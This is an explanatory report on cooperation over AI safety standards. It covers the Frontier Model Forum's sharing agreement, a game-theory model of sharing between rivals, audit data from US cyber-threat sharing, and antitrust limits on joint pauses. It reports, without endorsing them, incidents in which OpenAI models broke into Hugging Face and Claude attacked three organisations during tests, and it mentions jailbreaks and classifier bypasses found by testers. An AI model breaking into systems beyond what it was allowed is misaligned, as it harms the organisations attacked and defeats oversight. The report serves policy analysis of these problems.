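# How research institutions, companies and governments can cooperate on AI safety standards

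## Who holds safety information and why it needs to be shared

An AI safety standard is an agreed written specification of how to test an AI model, manage its risks or document what its developer did. Writing one requires evidence about what the most capable models can do and how their safeguards fail, and no single organisation has all of it. Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold most of this evidence. Independent evaluators, universities, government testing institutes, regulators and standards bodies hold the rest, and each has reasons to keep some of what it knows private.

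An incident in July 2026 illustrates how safety information can be split between organizations. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, reported a security breach. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said about a week later that its own models had caused the breach while it was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face could study the damage on its own servers, but OpenAI had the models and the test records. Hugging Face's 23-page account of the attack drew on contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, July 29, 2026).

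### What each participant knows

Developers know what data they trained their models on, which safety problems came up during development and how the models scored on internal tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, most of this information is unavailable to outsiders, and the leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Developers don't have this information about their rivals either. Separately built models may have the same weaknesses, so a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's, and neither company can find that out alone.

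Independent evaluators can sometimes compare safety information across companies. In the first half of 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information about how the companies use them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). This let it make comparisons that none of the four could have made, but such access is unusual. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside testing still runs through an interface that lets the tester query a model but not see the systems around it. Even the evaluators who spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack could not query the model involved.

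University researchers have specialised knowledge and no product to defend, but training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so they cannot afford to build their own to check a company's claims. Access to the finished model closes only part of the gap between researchers and companies. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of disputes in which outsiders seek evidence from AI companies, identifies seven sources of inequality between the two sides. Besides model access, they include data, internal documentation, expertise, computing power and the software tools developers build for their own use.

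Government testing institutes are a different kind of outsider. The main ones are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the standards agency NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They sit inside governments that hold classified knowledge about weapons and hostile hackers, which no company can collect for itself. They depend on developers for the models. When Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers (the filters that detect harmful requests), government testers found ways around them that the companies then used to strengthen their safeguards, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

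A regulator can obtain information that companies would rather not share. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. It can demand documents, obtain models for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw a model (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It also gets information from public complaints and advice from a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Its weak point is capacity, as the unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, The Next Web reported.

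Standards bodies know how to turn scattered practices into a standard that many organisations can apply. They don't run frontier models, so their drafts can only be as good as the evidence others provide. They also work slowly compared with the pace of AI development. In October 2025, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up the standards that support the AI Act, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*.

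### What they can share, and what binds them

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, covers three kinds of sensitive material in its members' sharing agreement: vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Its brief of May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, defines them. Adding what evaluators, governments and standards bodies exchange gives a longer list:

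- Vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in a model or its safeguards. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden, exploits one.
- Threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- Evaluation results, above all evidence that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or could act on its own in dangerous ways.
- Test methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page includes a July 2026 brief on testing models in several languages for dangerous knowledge.
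- Incidents, with their causes and the repairs.
- Research findings, for example on how to monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision).
- Draft standards and draft procedures. At a workshop that NIST (2026) held in May, James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike presented a draft framework for investigating attacks on AI systems.

The risk of sharing safety information depends on its type. People can use a working jailbreak to cause harm until the developer fixes the flaw. Evaluators can usually share a description of a test method freely, but they need to restrict access to the test questions because a model trained on them will get an inflated score.

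A standard has force only when a law refers to it, a contract requires it or a company promises to follow it. Both laws and company promises provide for outside scrutiny of developers, one of the subjects that Charnock, Williams and colleagues cover. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises independent evaluation "when available and feasible", a voluntary commitment that the company can change. Illinois's law SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A standard would specify what a competent evaluator should examine and how, in technical detail that neither the framework nor the law provides.

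The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sits awkwardly between these categories. Companies choose whether to sign it, but it describes how to comply with duties that the AI Act imposes on signatories and non-signatories alike. Before August 2026 the AI Office could only talk to companies about those duties; since then it "can compel", in the words of Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

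### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's brief uses four dimensions to distinguish "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", terms that people often use interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
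| Direction | Several directions | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Sharing and reporting differ mostly in obligation. Sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust, so participants stop if they expect to be penalized, sued or put at a disadvantage for what they share. Reporting is usually required by a law or an order when a defined event occurs. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants near misses and odd signals to go through voluntary channels, and it warns that companies will share less if voluntary sharing can trigger a duty to report. The argument is reasonable, but the Forum has a stake in it because its members would have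 to file the reports and would benefit from narrow definitions and longer deadlines. The Forum itself takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for the NIST workshop.

A regulator can know about an incident without receiving a formal report, as a recent case in Europe shows. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to both the Office and the public, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). But in September a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another event, the "RubyGems" incident, although the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas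 signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Euractiv article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty applies.

### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means making information available to a specific audience, which may be competitors, a government, vetted researchers or the public. The same fact can be useful to one audience and harmful if shared with another, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends asking who is best placed to use the information. For example, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues think outsiders could judge how fast AI research is being automated if they knew what share of its computing power a developer spends on running its own internal models. Publishing detailed figures could also reveal business strategy and push rivals to speed up their own automation. The researchers propose giving the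 public a rough summary and giving the exact figures to regulators, or to auditors who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and "the actor may face consequences". All of these elements are necessary, so an actor that explains itself only when it chooses is not accountable, and neither is one that must answer questions but faces no possible consequences. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, not that they occur, and he counts a ruined reputation among them. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman can expose a failure and leave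 parliament to act on it. By the same logic, an evaluator with no power to punish can be part of an accountability arrangement if a board or a regulator acts on its findings.

Bovens's later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation. A company that calls itself accountable is usually claiming the virtue. It may still lack the mechanism, which is easier to check for.

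The Hugging Face incident shows that transparency does not guarantee accountability. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Two days later its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the attack, and on July 24 the company promised a technical report but gave no date, Fortune (2026) reported that day. The disclosure was real, but the public could not oblige OpenAI to add to it. Bovens allows that a journalist can be a forum and bad publicity a consequence, so OpenAI faced limited accountability, but it still decided what to explain and when.

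In October the European Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. By early December it was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could follow that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission could question the companies, judge their answers and punish them, but the answers were not given to the public. The extent of its power to punish is open to argument, because the AI Act exempts research activities and both companies' incidents happened during tests.

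### Why participants keep secrets

A confidentiality rule limits who may see information and what they may do with it. Limits on use matter as much as limits on access. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, may use what they receive from one another only for listed safety and security purposes. There are five common reasons for such rules.

The risk of misuse is the strongest reason to withhold safety information. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods because publishing them would help attackers while much of the world still relies on the weaker systems.

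The same case also involved national security, since the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Such partial secrecy has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that people learned something was wrong without learning what, and that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

Trade secrets are harder to weigh. Details of how a company uses its models internally can reveal the workflow that gives it an edge, and the company will not share them if it expects to lose that edge. But secrecy can also hide bad practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts intellectual property and security as legitimate reasons for withholding information about training data, but notes that withholding it can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

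Legal exposure also discourages sharing, because a frank account of a failure gives prosecutors and plaintiffs evidence. Lawmakers can reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish conduct within stated limits. The European Commission has taken a smaller step by clarifying that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The remaining reason for withholding information is to avoid embarrassment. This protects only the participant, and it is the reason participants are least likely to admit. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues concede that a company whose models work with little human oversight may attract unwelcome scrutiny by disclosing this, and that even a careful summary cannot fully remove that risk. For evaluators working inside a company, Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that the company may redact sensitive details but the evaluator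 keeps editorial control, so that the company cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The evaluator also tells readers whether a redaction affects the report's conclusions.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a passage was withheld to stop an attacker or to protect an executive. It is therefore more useful to examine the arrangement than the motive, by asking who sees what, who can check it, and what happens if a participant fails to do its part. In the case of the cryptographic weaknesses, the two companies and the US government have seen the findings, though the joint statement does not specify how much detail each side has. The government can check the findings, but outside cryptographers cannot repeat the work because its methods are secret. The statement mentions no legal duty to report such a discovery and no penalty for a developer that keeps one to itself.

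## How competing companies share threats and vulnerabilities

In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share dangerous discoveries with one another. Whether it lasts depends on what a company gains by giving useful information to a competitor, and on whether anyone would notice if the company stopped sharing.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

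When the Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, its founders gave it the job of setting up secure channels for safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of preparation, in which Forum staff worked with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could share and to put legal protections in place. Forum staff also tested sharing with material that members were making public anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum arranged to notify their counterparts at the other companies.

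The agreement can also cover findings that a company would otherwise keep to itself. Its three categories probably differ a good deal in what they cost the sender:

- Threats are facts about somebody else, so passing them on reveals little about the sender.
- Reporting a vulnerability means admitting a weakness, though often one that the recipient has too. Besides jailbreaks, this category includes data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
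- Evidence of a capability of concern may tell a rival what an unreleased model can do.

Only the six members receive the information, and the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine ways they may use it. Four concern security: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse or intrusion, preparing for incidents, and finding and repairing flaws in the company's own systems. Three concern the models: safety training, safety evaluations and defences against known attacks. The other two are safety research and writing internal safety policies. A member may not use a rival's disclosure to improve its own product in other ways.

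That line is hard to enforce. As part of safe development, for example, a company may generate artificial training data to close a known safety gap. The engineers who do this may well learn something about how the rival built its model, and they will still know it when they move on to other work.

The other safeguards are what the Forum calls its legal and technical infrastructure, which is meant to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and keep the companies within competition law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers who share such information directly risk breaking antitrust rules and therefore need a third party, either a government or a private body, to handle it.

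The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged information in the categories the agreement covers. This included security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose. The Forum's May brief says the sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

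Neither document records how many findings the members exchanged, who sent them or which fixes followed. The results may be as good as the Forum says, but its own statements are the only evidence so far.

In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*), which is easier for outsiders to judge than its earlier work. A company that receives many jailbreaks needs a way to decide which to address first. The proposed rating grades a jailbreak by how much extra capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. It is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

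### Sharing evidence that rivals copy models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to protect themselves against Chinese competitors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three were exchanging information to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It has many legitimate uses, but it becomes adversarial when someone does it on a large scale against the stronger model's terms of service.

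In June, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives a safety argument for stopping distillation. He said in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, so criminals can use a copy without restrictions once somebody releases it openly. The companies also have a commercial reason to stop it, since the copies compete with the originals. Both arguments can be true, and outsiders cannot tell which of them determines what the companies exchange.

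I expect copying to be among the easiest problems for rivals to cooperate on. The company sending a warning describes a third party's behaviour rather than its own mistakes, and a recipient with the same problem can act on it immediately. So this episode is only weak evidence that the companies would also tell one another about their own embarrassing failures. Even on copying, they wanted legal assurance. Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

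### A game of sharing and withholding

A simple game shows when sharing between rivals can last. Suppose two developers, A and B, each make one safety finding a month. Sharing a finding lowers the sender's payoff by 2, through staff time, legal risk and lost advantage, and raises the recipient's by 5. The numbers are invented. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B shares | B withholds |
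| --- | --- | --- |
| A shares | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the companies deal with each other only once, each saves 2 by withholding its finding, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would get 3 if both shared.

This can change if the companies expect to keep meeting and each will stop sharing for good after a single breach by the other. Let *d* be the value of a gain next month relative to the same gain now, so *d* = 0.9 means it is worth 90% as much. Continued sharing is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*), while withholding brings 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good as withholding when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5, or *d* ≥ 0.4.

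If the cost of sharing falls from 2 to 1, mutual sharing yields 4 each, the condition becomes 4/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5, and the threshold for *d* drops to 0.2. In general, the threshold equals the sender's cost divided by the recipient's benefit. In this model, the Forum's confidentiality, legal review and limits on use all reduce the cost, while its narrow scope and severity rating should raise the benefit.

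All of this assumes that B can detect a breach. B can check what A shares, for instance by trying a jailbreak on its own model, but it can't tell whether A has kept anything back, because silence from A may only mean that A found nothing that month.

Suppose B notices a withheld finding with probability *q*. If A withholds once, it saves 2 now but has probability *q* of losing 3 in every later month. Those losses are equivalent to losing 3*d*/(1 − *d*) today. A keeps sharing only if 2 ≤ 3*qd*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 2/(2 + 3*q*). If sharing costs 1 instead of 2, the condition is *d* ≥ 1/(1 + 4*q*).

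| Chance that the partner notices withholding | Lowest *d* at which sharing holds, cost 2 | Lowest *d*, cost 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 0% | sharing never holds | sharing never holds |

Making sharing easier helps in every row except the last. If nobody can detect withholding, it has no consequences, so a company that cares only about its own payoff will withhold and collect the payoff of 5 every month until its partner stops sharing too.

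B could treat every silence as a breach, but this would punish honest partners. A developer that has nothing to report in one month out of five would set off the punishment after five months on average. In a group of six, stopping the whole exchange would also hurt the innocent members. A better remedy is to make contributions easier to see. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the AI security field, suggests membership fees, norms about contributing, and reporting requirements tied to the benefits of membership. An evaluator such as METR, which has seen inside several companies, might also notice when one of them has known for months about a flaw that another has not heard of.

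The game leaves out some things that probably make real cooperation easier. Engineers at different companies know one another and may share information because they think it's the right thing to do. A company may also benefit when a rival is safe, since a disaster at one developer could lead to regulation of them all.

Economists have studied the same problem in computer security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models a company that can reach a given level of security for less money when it receives information from others, and so cuts its own security budget. All the companies can still be better off. But unless something rewards them for contributing, each tries to free-ride on the others' security spending, and they all invest too little. An AI developer would be doing the same if it employed fewer people to attack its own models because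 it counted on its rivals to find the jailbreaks.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose are more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, and the gains are greater for larger companies and in more competitive industries, where customers can easily switch between products. Frontier developers fit that description rather well. Both models are theoretical, though, and I don't think anybody outside the companies has the data to tell which describes them better. That would require knowing what each company shares and how that changes its safety spending.

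### What happened in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity offers two older designs to compare with the Forum. Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs, let organisations in one sector, such as water, finance or health care, exchange information about attacks. Gekker and colleagues consider them effective and attribute this to their combining governance, reporting, day-to-day coordination and links to government in one lasting institution. IT-ISAC, the centre for the information technology industry, writes in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that people regarded ISACs as ineffective not too long ago, but that the model has since proved its worth. These are the opinions of people in the field, and IT-ISAC is not neutral because it is an ISAC itself.

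Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free and voluntary US government service, is much better documented. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from the AI testing institute CAISI) set it up in 2016. Participants submit defensive measures and "indicators", which are technical signs of an attack, and the system passes them on to other participants in machine-readable form. The law behind it, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, exempts such sharing from antitrust rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes this exemption as a model for AI.

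The same law required regular audits. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG).

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
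| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation in the programme was growing until 2020, and the volume of information shared had more than doubled in a year. But DHS OIG (2022), which audited 2019 and 2020, found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. By the end of 2021, half of the participants had left.

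The volume figures depend on very few contributors. In 2022 one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part, and the collection for federal users shrank by 99%. According to The Record's account of the 2024 audit, the agency left over unspecified security concerns, and membership was falling because there was no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one private cybersecurity platform that joined in March of that year and supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one.

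It's hard to say how useful the items were. The private participants the auditors interviewed called the service useful and effective, but only ten of the 135 participants they approached gave any feedback, and none of the ten was a federal agency. Satisfied users may have been more willing to answer.

Sharing through AIS was free, automated and legally protected, but most participants still left. In terms of the game, making sharing easy is not enough if the benefit is small. This supports the Forum's preference for a few highly relevant findings over a large flow of data. Meserole likewise told Congress that channels for frontier AI should favour signal over volume. AIS also relied on a small number of contributors, which is a concern for AI developers. A group of six could easily depend on one or two generous members without anybody outside knowing it, and might lose most of its value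 if one of them left.

The arrangements also differ in who can check them. An inspector general with a legal mandate examined AIS, published counts that embarrassed the agency, and made recommendations the agency had to answer. Nobody has a comparable role at the Forum.

### Proposals for an AI sharing centre

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pointed to ISACs as a rough model for sharing sensitive AI research within a limited group. The idea became US policy in July 2025, when the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, together with CAISI and the White House's cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive notes that this would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably exchange warnings through it and brief the government, which could then alert the operators of essential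 services.

Progress on a US AI information-sharing center has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a memo with several options was still making its way through the government and that he knew of no launch date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). He wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already do. The White House has since announced a separate group in which AI developers and essential services share software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). CISA had no visible part in the government's latest AI security project by October, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

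IT-ISAC thinks a new centre is unnecessary. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing. It adds that existing centres already discuss AI threats with their members, and that nothing prevents the government from giving them more information. Gekker and colleagues disagree, saying that existing channels can't reliably collect reports of AI-specific incidents, remove the sensitive details and pass the rest on to competing developers, so a failure at one company often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. They consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second-highest priority in AI security.

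I think the two sides are partly talking about different problems. A bank's own ISAC seems the right place to discuss criminals who use AI to attack the bank. The case for a specialised body is much stronger when the problem is a flaw inside an AI model, because a banking or water ISAC has neither the model nor the expertise to study it.

The proposals also differ on whom to admit. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden backdoors in AI models, would bring together developers, data centre operators and security agencies, and it criticises the Forum for lacking government participation. Gekker and colleagues would include major deployers, the companies that build AI models into their own services, with tiered access so that not every member sees everything. Each added group brings knowledge that the six developers lack, but also makes leaks more likely and free-riding harder to spot. A developer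 may also hesitate to describe a failure to its customers or to an agency that could investigate it.

The most open proposal came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by the chip maker NVIDIA. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the alliance's plans, announced in August 2026, for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organisations, and analyse the causes together. SAFE could then publish the lessons as tests, detection rules and guidance that anyone can use. Its governance would be independent so that no single vendor could control the findings.

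The duty to notify would fill a gap. Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's models broke into in July, is not a member of the Forum and waited about a week to learn who was responsible. Reports of near misses may be even more valuable. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that when an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails, it never makes the news, although other companies running similar agents would want to know about it.

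SAFE is still a draft, however, and its backers want it to focus on learning rather than blame or enforcement. That should make people more willing to report, but it also means that a member who reports nothing has little to fear. The game shows the same weakness in the Forum's arrangement.

### What outsiders can verify about the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has not published its agreement. Its page *FMF Information Sharing* summarises the three categories and lists an announcement, a progress update and an issue brief. The public can't tell from these summaries whether a member ever has to share anything, how quickly it must do so, or what happens if it misuses a rival's disclosure. The obvious criticism is that outsiders can't check whether the companies keep to the agreement.

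It is hard for outsiders to grade companies on what they share with each other. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts sharing between companies only if it goes beyond what they disclose publicly, which the public can't observe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Amazon 75% for sharing information with peers and governments. That score measures how well Amazon describes its intentions, because the quoted evidence comes from Amazon's own safety framework, including a promise to share "threat patterns and indicators" through bodies such as the Forum.

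The Forum makes a serious case for a small private group. Working jailbreaks and evidence about weapons capabilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, so few people should receive them. A narrow scope also lets the Forum bring together the teams that build the defences, who will presumably stop coming if most of what they receive is irrelevant. The Forum warns that a vague mandate can leave participants with a lot of irrelevant information but without the information they most need. Meserole adds that building on relationships that already work is faster than creating new institutions.

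The Forum also describes its current membership as a first step. In February 2026 it said it would try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and would build more channels to governments where needed. It plans to distribute some safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. In his June testimony, Meserole still listed the same six members.

These arguments justify keeping the contents of the exchange secret, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding its rules or how much the members use it. The audits of AIS gave yearly totals and showed that the programme depended on one contributor, without exposing any indicators or naming the company. The Forum could publish the number of findings its members exchange each year, the share of them that led to a repair and the typical delay before a warning goes out. Its new severity rating would also let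 it break down jailbreaks by seriousness without describing them.

Because there are only six members, competitors could probably guess from the totals alone which company had a bad year, and that company might report less the next time. An outside auditor who sees the individual records and publishes only a judgement would reduce that risk, provided the auditor could also ask each company what it had withheld.

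## What competition law allows companies to agree

Rival developers are more likely to keep an agreement when each can detect and respond to breaches by the others. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) makes this harder to arrange, because a firm commitment with monitoring and penalties is also good evidence that competitors have colluded.

Courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors to delay products because customers benefit when companies fear losing them. Suppose two developers could each release a better model in March. If only one waits until September to finish its safety tests, it will lose customers to the other. If both agree to wait, neither loses customers to the other, and their subscribers spend six months paying for older models without a better alternative. The delay may be wise, but customers can't tell whether the companies chose it for safety or to save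 money.

### The two tests in US law

Since 1890, Section 1 of the Sherman Act has prohibited every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without asking why the companies made them or what effect they had. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output usually fall into this group, because judges consider them very likely to harm competition. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. The plaintiff first has to show substantial harm. The companies can respond by showing a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same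 benefit.

Both tests apply only to agreements. A developer that delays a model on its own initiative does not break Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts have refused to treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages. A company can therefore spend years in court even if the federal government approves of its conduct.

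### Why safety is a limited defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety justification for limiting competition. An engineers' association had forbidden its members, through its code of ethics, to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and that judges could not reopen the question for one industry.

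Safety can still matter under the ruling. Developers can argue that joint testing gives customers a more reliable product, because a competitive market rewards reliability. But the ruling excludes the argument that everyone is better off because developers stopped competing, which is roughly the argument for a joint pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some room for a different outcome with AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But he thinks a company's chief lawyer is unlikely to want years of litigation to find out whether a court would agree.

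European law is somewhat more flexible on this point. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but companies can in principle justify any of them, even a joint limit on output. They must show that the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research agreements automatically. For competitors, the exemption applies only up to a combined market share of 25%, and it generally excludes limits on output or sales. A group that included the largest frontier developers would probably exceed that share and have to justify its agreement under the general rule.

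### A vulnerability, a common test and a joint delay

Suppose one developer finds a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model, and sends the rival the prompt and a fix. A US court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the companies should win because they made both models safer without setting a price or withholding a product. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* likewise expects most cooperation of this kind to survive a legal challenge.

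The answer could change if the sender also mentioned its planned release date or prices, which the rival could use to plan its own. Giving a rival access to an unreleased model carries some of the same risk, because the rival may infer what is coming. If the two companies also agreed not to sell the affected feature until both had repaired it, they would be limiting output. If the exchange became something no developer could compete without, shutting out a newcomer might count as an unlawful boycott.

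A common evaluation, such as a shared test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, is also fairly safe legally as long as each company decides for itself what to do about the result. The test makes models easier to compare and saves duplicate work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic did a limited version of this, with each running its own internal tests on the other's public models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) says they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators.

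The legal risk rises if companies promise one another not to release a model that fails a safety test, or if they write a test that a competitor's type of product cannot pass. For example, a rule that developers must be able to recall a released model would exclude every open-weight model, because users keep their own copies. The rule might be justified for some dangers, but the companies would need evidence that it addresses those dangers and isn't just a way to exclude open competitors. Publishing the test method and letting outsiders help write it would help their case.

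A joint delay is the hardest of these cases. If three developers agree to hold back their next models for three months because one of them failed a hacking test, they are competitors agreeing not to sell. A court could condemn the agreement *per se*, without considering the failed test. Felstead analyzes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and resume once it has adequate safeguards. He finds that the legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause.

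| Design | How it works | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to have their models tested, notify one another of failures and stop work | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, whose findings trigger a pause by all | Uncertain, because the auditor is independent but one company's failure still stops its rivals |
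| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

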